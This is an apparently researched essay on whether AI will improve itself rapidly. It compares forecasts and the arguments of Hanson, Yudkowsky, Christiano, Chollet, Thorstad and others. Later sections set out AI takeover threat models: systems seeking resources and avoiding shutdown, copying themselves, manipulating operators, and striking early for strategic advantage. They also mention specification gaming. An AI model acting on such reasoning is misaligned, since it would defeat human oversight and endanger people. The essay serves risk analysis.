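In the first future, the trend stalls. If more compute and data do not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, developers would need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer. A shortage of chips or electricity, or a sudden shock to the supply of either, could also stall progress. Favaro and Clark consider this future unlikely because every ability they can measure has kept improving along the same curve. This is only moderate support for their view, since they also acknowledge that such a curve can flatten later.

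In the second future, feedback is only partial but its gains keep compounding, and people still set the direction. In their essay for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark say the evidence suggests "we're likely heading into this scenario". They expect companies of 100 people to do the work of 10,000 or more, though each speed-up exposes the next bottleneck. Besides code review, Anthropic has already hit another bottleneck, as its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

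In the third, AI systems design and train their own successors. This would require the technical trends to continue and AI to acquire the kind of ingenuity behind major human discoveries. Progress would then depend on how much compute was available and how quickly AI found more efficient methods. People would mostly check the work. Favaro and Clark are least certain about whether such systems would remain under control. The systems might solve the problem of control themselves, or small faults in today's models might grow with each generation.

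In Favaro and Clark's account, only research taste separates the second future from the third. They suggest that taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. The comparison doesn't prove much, because a person can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, but may need months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, so there is far less feedback to train on.

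### The forecasts

Several people who hold this view have published dates. The table compares Clark's forecast with two from November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecast of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the other in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
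|---|---|---|
| Clark, 4 May 2026 | A frontier model trains its own successor without people | 30% for 2027; 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
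| Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark described his milestone as someone telling an AI system to "make a better version of yourself" and the system doing so entirely on its own. Public test results persuaded him. The best score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. On a test of reproducing published research, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent to 95.5 per cent in 15 months. AI agents did less well at training small models for particular tests. The best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent in spring 2026, compared with 51 per cent for the versions that companies' own researchers had trained.

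In all of these tests, somebody else sets the goal, so they are much better evidence about engineering than about choosing what to study. Clark accepts this, and says the need for creative ideas is why he does not expect full automation in 2027. He also says that if no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency that people must fix. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Axios notes that such talk supports the company's image as the responsible laboratory.

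The AI Futures Project abruptly changed its forecast of when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported that their dates for this milestone had hardly moved. At the time, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given a speedup that large less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by then.

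They then estimated the date in several ways. Extending recent gains in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their forecasting model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. Runs that also matched a smaller effect in May gave later dates.

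These results agree fairly well, but most of them rest on data from one company, so they are not independent. METR itself would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasting model had also just failed badly, and the group had not worked out why, which is a reason to put little weight on the February date. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Mowshowitz, who thinks the group moved in the right direction, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

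Patel's change of mind was larger. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. For a year and a half he had argued that models' weak ability to learn limits their productivity, a view he still defends in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). METR's findings and data from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the change, but his main argument is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, one reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

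Patel concedes that AI has mostly succeeded at well-defined problems and has shown little ability to ask deep new questions or found new fields. He argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so they may value a new theory more than the answer to a particular question. AI companies mainly want a training recipe that works, whether or not anyone can explain it, so a system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could be very useful to them. As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years before its publication in 2017, since many of them already knew about attention, its central technique.

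One weakness in the comparison with mathematics is that a change to a training recipe is harder to check than a formal proof. A computer can check a proof with little computation, and a proof that passes stays correct. A training change that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only sure test is an expensive training run. In the April demonstration at Anthropic, for example, the agents' method beat the human researchers' at small scale, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

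Patel and the AI Futures Project both expect AI that masters AI research to become expert at everything else soon afterwards. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report provides no evidence that this expertise would soon follow. METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI will take over this research, but they doubt that an AI that excels at it could quickly obtain the data needed to train models for work in other fields.

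## The bounded view: improvement stays slow, shared or limited

People who doubt that AI will quickly surpass human ability make different claims. Some think there will be no intelligence explosion, because improvements become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. Some expect explosive growth, but through many small steps across the whole economy, so that nobody gets far ahead. Others accept that AI may improve very quickly inside a laboratory, but expect hospitals, courts and factories to change only as fast as people can reorganise them. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others. For example, hospitals taking ten years to adopt an AI system would tell us little about how quickly its developer can build the next one.

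### Many small innovations

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that no single system would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. The debate opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good at making better tools. It plans to improve them in secret, using each set to make the next, until it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make other tools, and bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

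The nearest real example Hanson knew was the computer engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, without ever becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have changed this, because most tools need a few key ideas plus "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He thought the same was true of AI, and expected a large stock of knowledge to matter more than a clever design.

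Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the leading competitor gets ahead. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when winning once makes winning again more likely. It narrows when quality depends on many small choices, when competitors buy from each other, and when they can copy each other's work. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form, whereas the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

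Hanson still expected rapid change. In a review of the debate, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2013) explains that Hanson thought people would learn to copy human minds into software, and that cheap copies would quickly transform the economy. Yudkowsky took him to be forecasting an economy that doubles every month.

Yudkowsky replied that better software helped Engelbart's team work but left their brains, the most important part of the loop, unchanged. He saw the same pattern in evolution, since natural selection produced cats but the cats did not improve natural selection. An AI able to rewrite its whole design would have no such fixed part, so he considered past growth a poor guide to its progress.

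Hanson answered that this theory was new and untested, and that it fitted history badly. It implied that the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, yet the three jumps in growth look similar in size. It also seemed to imply that writing led to farming and scientific thinking led to industry. But few early farmers could write, and scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without producing an industrial revolution.

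Research on today's models supports Hanson's view of small innovations, but gives less support to his conclusion. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. These are modest improvements of the kind Hanson had in mind, but they are also ordinary machine-learning work that a company with hundreds of thousands of agents could do in private. A company that can supply thousands of small insights itself has much less need of a wider community.

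Hanson has since noted, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that academic progress, measured by citations, does not come in large lumps in any field. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which the progress of 2025 and 2026 makes very hard to defend. His point about lumps doesn't depend on that forecast, since progress can be both steady and fast. In Hanson and Hanania's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), he compares firms to superintelligences that improve only slowly. However, a firm cannot upgrade its employees' brains, so the comparison leaves out the change that Yudkowsky considers decisive.

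### A slightly worse version comes first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano also expects progress without a sudden jump, but for a more general reason. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he points out that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, somebody will therefore build one that is nearly as good. That weaker system would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the best system could. The best system would then arrive in a world full of strong rivals, with only a small lead over them.

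Christiano called this a "slow takeoff" and predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading. Suppose one doubling takes 16 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. This growth meets Christiano's condition, because the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. Yet the whole infinite series takes only 32 years, and only eight of those remain when the four-year doubling begins.

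Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor suggests how the argument could fail. In it, *k* is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the total from 10 improvements to 100, and at 1 the total has no limit. Near that point, a system that is slightly worse at improving itself could be far less useful, which contradicts Christiano's premise. But if *k* rises gradually over several years, the growing totals would be a warning. The disagreement is then about how quickly *k* rises through the values just below 1.

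Gradual progress may also give no warning to people outside the company making it. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. It may have improved gradually for the people building it, but the public saw a sudden leap when it beat the champion Lee Sedol. An AI company that kept its best models to itself could surprise governments and competitors in the same way.

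Christiano no longer expects much time before superintelligence. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from November, he gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows development, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is consistent with his 2018 argument, which concerned the size of the steps between one system and the next and set no minimum time for each step.

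### Minds that depend on their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, made a more sweeping case in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked.

Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and a human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

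The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and complained about people using it to draw conclusions about AI. Yudkowsky used a simple rule for predicting coin flips to explain the problem. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads, which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule can estimate the bias of any coin, but a person can also detect that a sequence strictly alternates between heads and tails, and the rule can't. In a universe without patterns, neither would do better than chance. The real world is full of patterns, so some methods work on a wider range of real problems than others. The theorem gives no reason to think that people have the most general method possible.

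Chollet also argued that a mind needs a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up in the wild, he wrote, never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that human children have nearly always grown up around other people, so evolution had no reason to produce brains that could manage without them. Their failure to develop it alone doesn't show that an engineered mind would need the same upbringing, or decades of experience instead of days. He pointed out that the original AlphaGo had started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch by playing against itself, and within three days it was far better than any person.

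Go is an unusually favourable example. Its rules never change, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and the winner is always clear. A system trying to learn biology would have to wait for cells to grow. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a machine can sometimes learn without human culture, but not that it could avoid slow physical experiments.

Chollet also argued that the environment limits what a very intelligent mind can do. If brains were what mattered, he reasoned, people with exceptionally high IQs would live far outside the normal human range and take over the world, which they don't. He added that a single AI could not design a better one, because it takes a whole civilisation to build an AI. Yudkowsky replied that the differences between people are tiny compared with the differences that are possible. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average, and it did not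 run 10,000 times faster. Applied to chimpanzees, Chollet's reasoning would wrongly imply that people could never reach the Moon, because even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. In response to the point about civilisation, Yudkowsky noted that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who were coordinating their moves online. Large groups of people combine their abilities inefficiently, and closely connected AI systems might combine theirs much better.

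Chollet's last argument, and the hardest to dismiss, is that the world already contains many systems that improve themselves. Robots help make better robots, and scientists build on earlier science. Yet in his view physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training, specialise more narrowly and have more trouble coordinating. Because some bottleneck always appears, he expected progress to be roughly linear even if intelligence increased.

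In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky called it odd to claim that no complex system grows exponentially, since the world economy has done so. That is a good answer to Chollet's general rule, but steady exponential growth is still far from an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear and blamed human bureaucracies, without giving evidence that they were the cause. He also guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but still had to run experiments on ordinary computers, progress might speed up only 50-fold. On that estimate, bottlenecks could absorb 95 per cent of the gain, though half a century of research would still fit into a year.

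### The burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad set out to test the growth claim itself. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He defines the hypothesis by three parts:

1. The quantity that grows is the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves.
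2. Its growth accelerates, and goes on accelerating for a sustained period.
3. The growth continues until it breaks with all previous history, leaving humanity's fate in the hands of systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow to produce a sudden jump in AI capability. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even doubling every two years takes 20 years. In a Bostrom model that Thorstad cites, it takes just under 18 months. Rapid growth can also stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 paper calculated that, if the trend continued, the population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

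Thorstad argues that the claim that an explosion will happen is extreme and starts out improbable, so its defenders need strong evidence. He then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down, though he does not try to prove that an explosion is impossible.

One argument for slow improvement is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Putting AI systems in charge of research would not change this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

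Bottlenecks can also limit improvement. By Amdahl's law, the steps that don't speed up can hold back a whole process even when most of it becomes instant. Physical limits and high costs also slow growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide, and each new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

His remaining reason is that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

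Thorstad then argues that the two leading philosophical defences do not overcome these doubts. Chalmers's example of Alan Turing comes from one moment at the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that large gains will continue. Bostrom argues from the history of computer chips that if capability doubles every 18 months while effort stays constant, recalcitrance must be falling as capability rises. Thorstad objects that effort did not stay constant, since the research needed to keep chips improving at the same percentage rate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

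This objection is weaker than it looks because the research needed for each added transistor fell steeply, even though the research needed for each doubling rose. A doubling in 2014 added vastly more transistors than a doubling in 1971. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for each added unit, so it fell if the units are transistors. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the number of transistors.

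That claim depends on the scale used. In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much in games between them. If a program gains 400 rating points every few years, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows tenfold with each gain. Thorstad could reply that anyone who predicts an explosion should say which scale matters and why, and that nobody has done this convincingly.

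His point about ideas also leaves open whether a growing AI workforce could outpace the growing difficulty of finding them. If each advance makes it possible to run more AI researchers, their total output can still rise even as each new idea becomes harder to find. Physical limits may also be far away. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of ignoring this "bounded, therefore harmless", and gives the example of a supernova, which is dangerous even though its heat is finite.

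Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously slow research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is therefore much weaker against AI that becomes somewhat better than the best human experts than against intelligence that grows by many orders of magnitude. He thinks anyone who expects a catastrophe without explosive growth has more to prove. They would need to explain how one AI system could come to dominate while others compete with it, how a system without extraordinary powers could destroy humanity's future, and why people should act now if the danger is distant.

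### Quick progress, slow effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) hold the most prominent current version of the bounded view, and they accept much more about AI than Chollet did. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they expect the speed of society's transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal".

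Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They ask how testing could become faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation. They reject both the conclusion some people draw, that AI will change little, and the assumption others make, that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

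They also doubt that AI is as close to automating research as some tests suggest. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, which most tests use, and its performance on open-ended work. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

Patel answers that AI research has plenty of checkable measures of its own. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, had objected that finding measures an AI cannot game is most of the work. Patel replies that real advances show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. This makes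 an advance easier to recognise after somebody has found it, but it helps an agent less in deciding which expensive experiment to run first.

The argument about institutions has a different weakness, which is that they don't slow every use of AI. Hospitals and regulators can slow its use in medicine, but an AI company needs no clinical trial before it lets a model write training code, and criminals ignore the rules. Slow adoption could even make matters worse if hospitals and power companies were still using old defences when much more capable systems arrived. Kapoor and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by calling for a broad range of defences, of which they consider society's resilience the most neglected. Yudkowsky goes further and asks why an AI that could design its own biological machinery would still depend on the human economy. Institutions would not slow such an AI, but it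 would need abilities far beyond those of any existing system.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a "software-only singularity" a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026). He thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher estimate. In this scenario, the software loop alone, with fixed compute and roughly fixed real-world data, keeps producing gains through many orders of magnitude, which might lead to ten years of progress in six months. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

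Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 per cent. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate the whole process of AI research in 2027, and that faster research would then quickly remove other weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data AI needs to learn something new. He and Erdil agree that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that either one is high enough to require a serious plan. They differ more visibly about 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence and Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry about as fast as a person.

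## The view that danger does not wait for self-improvement

Even if AI never improves itself far past human ability, it may still be very dangerous, though people who doubt that such self-improvement will happen often conclude otherwise. The familiar argument for danger is that an AI will improve itself until it is superintelligent, and that a superintelligent AI could overpower humanity. Refuting the first claim removes one route to disaster, but there may be others. People who hold the fourth view think a system could cause or enable very serious harm at an intermediate level of capability, well short of superintelligence, and that developers could reach that level by ordinary means, such as training larger models.

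The view that danger doesn't require self-improvement is compatible with any forecast about self-improvement. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Victoria Krakovna called an intelligence explosion relatively likely. But she wrote that general AI, able to do most tasks people can, would threaten humanity's survival even if an explosion were impossible.

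Several of her reasons concern goals. A self-driving car told only to reach the airport as fast as possible would ignore speed limits and pedestrians, because its goal gives them no weight. In one experiment, a program meant to design an oscillator instead built a makeshift radio that picked up the right signal from nearby computers. Even a system that understood human values perfectly might not adopt them. Almost any goal would also give a system a reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

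Krakovna's other reasons concern whether people can keep control of AI. Companies and governments have strong incentives to keep building more powerful systems. A system with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers, and researchers might skip inconvenient precautions against this. She also doubted that slow progress would keep people in charge, because it would give governments only months or years to respond, and they may need longer.

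Most of this explains why a system might work against people, but it doesn't establish how capable the system would have to be to do great damage. A system with bad goals but very little capability is only a nuisance.

### How much ability is enough

A hard takeoff, in which an AI rises to superhuman ability within a short time, would be enough to give it what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), the researcher Kaj Sotala argues that a hard takeoff isn't necessary, because an AI needs only some way of attacking that is better than humanity's defences. Since an attacker has to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time, a small lead in one field, such as biological warfare, might be enough. It might then not matter how far intelligence can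 rise above the human level.

Several things would affect how capable an AI must be to be dangerous. An AI that depended on power stations run by people would lose its electricity if it destroyed society, unless it could rebuild afterwards. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's essay, points out that this protection weakens as people automate more of the economy. An AI that cared about the people now alive would need subtler methods than one that cared only about calculating digits of pi. An AI that expected people to destroy it might attack before it was ready.

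In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala called the abilities that could make an AI dangerous "crucial capabilities" and gave social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. How capable an AI must be to be dangerous depends on the defences at the time. The threshold can be quite low, since a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. The published chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, places these capabilities anywhere between near-term specialised AI and full superintelligence.

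Sotala also defined a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. An AI with rivals might act at this level, well before it could be confident of taking over. For example, it might have a 5 per cent chance of success now and a 60 per cent chance after another year of preparation. If there were a 95 per cent chance that a rival would take over first, waiting would reduce its chance of success to 3 per cent. Several weak systems might act early for this reason and do enormous damage before people contained them.

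An AI could also become dangerous without escaping. Its owners might release it because they trusted it or because competitors had released theirs. Or its official role might only be to advise a company, but the managers might no longer dare to ignore its advice. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala describes a gradual version in which businesses and governments hand over one task after another to AI systems because they do the work more cheaply, until those systems run large parts of society.

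Sotala argues that these routes are alternatives, so blocking one is not enough. If five independent routes each had a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one succeeding would be almost 10 per cent. But the routes are not fully independent, because several would fail together if, for instance, AI systems turned out to be poor at running physical infrastructure. Sotala shows that the usual story is too narrow, but gives no probabilities, so the argument does not establish how large the risk is.

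### Yudkowsky's change of view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the strong view, later accepted that systems could become very capable without self-improvement. In an online chat in early September 2021, which MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a participant doubted that language models such as GPT-3 would easily lead to rapid self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little design complexity it took to produce systems with general abilities, and by how fast they improved with more compute.

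In their 2008 debate, Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many fields, while Yudkowsky expected a complex design to give one system ability in many fields. GPT-3 had a simpler design and more general abilities than Yudkowsky had argued for. He now thought scaling alone might take a system somewhat past human level. "You could have fast capability gain well before anything like a FOOM started," he wrote, using his word for a sudden intelligence explosion. AI might therefore stay below superintelligence for a while, though he was not sure this would help.

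Later that month, Yudkowsky explained the mistake to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in the second of their published conversations. He said that using 10,000 specialised AI chips and getting progress was "just a way of getting powerful capabilities" without self-improvement. He had concentrated on the most interesting way Hanson could be wrong and missed a more boring one, which came first. He thought his old arguments about self-improvement were still correct but concerned a later stage.

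Ngo was less forgiving and replied that an argument resting on the unstated assumption that nothing else will matter first becomes incorrect when something else does. Yudkowsky agreed, but said he had always presented self-improvement as a way for AI to go much further once it was capable enough, not as the way it would reach human-level generality. This doesn't fully match the earlier chat, where he described self-improvement as one of the "old tricks" he had thought necessary for reaching roughly human level and beyond.

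Yudkowsky still expected an intelligence explosion, because an AI well above human intelligence in every respect would see many possible improvements in its own code. One participant objected that today's learning algorithms might already be close to the best possible, which would leave only marginal improvements to find. Yudkowsky thought the change affected the order of events but did not make the situation less dangerous.

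### Six ordinary routes

Larger training runs are the route that surprised Yudkowsky. A model uses the same weights to predict text about chemistry, law and software, so it benefits from learning patterns that help with all of them. A larger network trained on more data can learn more of these patterns. But the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in the essay *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, notes that a linear increase in accuracy takes exponentially more compute. If every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, a developer that wants that gain every two years has to use ten times as much compute each time.

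Algorithmic progress by human researchers is another route. The compute needed to match GPT-2, for example, has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If a company's methods improved at that rate and it also quadrupled its training compute every year, its effective compute would grow tenfold each year. The essay argues that because such trends multiply, AI would advance very quickly even without self-improvement. This argument depends on the trends continuing, and nobody can keep quadrupling spending for long. Better methods also make existing capabilities cheaper, so many groups may be able to afford in a few years what only one company can afford today.

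Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can take a model beyond the human examples in its training data, because an automatic check rewards any answer that works, including one that no person has thought of. In a written statement of his views from September 2021, Ngo distinguished training on limited tasks from rewarding a system for achieving long-term goals in a rich environment. He attributed most of his probability of catastrophe to the second kind of training. He thought it was a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky disagreed that the environments would be hard to build, arguing that setting a difficult problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

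A developer can also use more compute when the model answers, by letting it reason at length before it replies or make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt at a problem has a 5 per cent chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help only if a person or program can recognise the right answer, and attempts by one model are rarely independent.

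Better scaffolds and tools help a model carry out long tasks. Written notes make up for a poor memory, and a program that runs tests can catch mistakes before they spread. Small improvements in reliability have large effects on long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task without error 37 per cent of the time, and raising the reliability of each step to 99.9 per cent raises that figure to 90 per cent. Carl Shulman, commenting on Ngo's statement, suggested that fewer errors in long chains of reasoning could bring disproportionate gains in programming, engineering, strategy and persuasion.

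Finally, the computers that trained a model can run many copies of it. Sotala considered a case in which hardware had improved faster than software, so that the first good program for general intelligence could immediately run in thousands or millions of copies. The copies can divide up a large job or try many approaches at once, but they share the same weaknesses, so they may all make the same mistake.

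AI now does part of the work behind most of these routes, so in practice they involve some feedback. The argument requires only that they would still produce more capable systems without that feedback.

People could misuse such systems before the systems had dangerous aims of their own. Nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, in a passage quoted in Rice's *Soft-hard takeoff*, says that AI which gives a skilled, well-funded group a decisive advantage will almost certainly come before high-level AI. Faster research could also create dangers outside AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. An AI that was good at physics or biology could contribute to such weapons even if it was bad at redesigning itself.

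### How much room lies between science and takeover

If AI becomes very useful for science well before it can overpower humans, people could use it to make later systems safer. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the size of the gap between these two levels of ability in the first of their conversations, held on 5 and 8 September 2021. Ngo thought the gap was probably large, and Yudkowsky thought it was small.

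Ngo noted that AI programs had beaten people at chess, Go and StarCraft, and predicted how proteins fold, without becoming capable of much else. He expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research while it was still far from general. Taking over the world requires other traits, such as long-term memory, motivation and the ability to pursue a goal for months. People have these traits because evolution favoured them, but an AI trained to answer questions might lack them. Ngo imagined an AI that was excellent at experiments lasting a few hours or days but forgot what it was doing after a week. Such a system could help researchers work out how to control more dangerous ones.

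Yudkowsky replied that a system that learns to drive red cars very well will also be able, or nearly able, to drive blue cars, even if it was never trained on one. He thought that the skills for advanced science and for gaining power over people overlap in the same way. A scientist must form hypotheses about the real world and find an experiment whose outcome will distinguish between them. Finding that experiment is a search for actions that lead to a particular result, and the same kind of search can find ways to deceive or defeat people.

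Ngo asked whether a system would be safer if it only wrote plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky accepted that a planner trained only on hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer. But he argued that the danger comes from the power of the search needed to find a plan, and that one extra line of code could turn the planner into a system that acts. Ngo then asked about a system that spent 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating its operators. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing molecular machinery would kill its operators if it spent 1 per cent of its time on how to do so.

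Their positions were closer than this suggests. Yudkowsky thought that an AI trained only on mathematics, with the general ability of a not very bright person, would probably not destroy the world. He could also imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before any catastrophe. He did not extend this to molecular engineering, which he considered a different kind of problem. He expected less than five years to pass between roughly human-level AI and AI that would destroy the world if someone gave it enough compute. Ngo agreed that people would find it very difficult to align arbitrarily capable systems.

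They also disagreed about what people would do with the extra time. Yudkowsky wanted a "pivotal act", an action powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a system that destroys the world. He thought this would take an AI noticeably better than people at molecular engineering, and such an AI would already be dangerous. Ngo considered less dramatic measures, such as monitoring that would let the United States and China trust each other enough to run a joint project, or strong enough evidence of danger to make leaders slow AI development. If those measures worked, a weaker and safer AI might be enough.

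Events since then have not settled the argument. AI has become very good at mathematics without causing a catastrophe, but Yudkowsky and Ngo had both allowed for that. Language models have gone further than Yudkowsky expected. In 2021 he doubted that enlarging GPT-3 alone would lead to general AI, partly because giving it more compute to answer a question did not make it search more deeply. Developers have since added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so today's models don't cleanly test whether he was right. These additions also weaken Ngo's case. He hoped that useful systems would lack the ability to pursue goals for long periods because nobody had trained them to do so, but companies now train agents for long tasks because customers want them. The gap between the two levels may be wide in principle, but developers may still cross it.

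### Gaining power before building a successor

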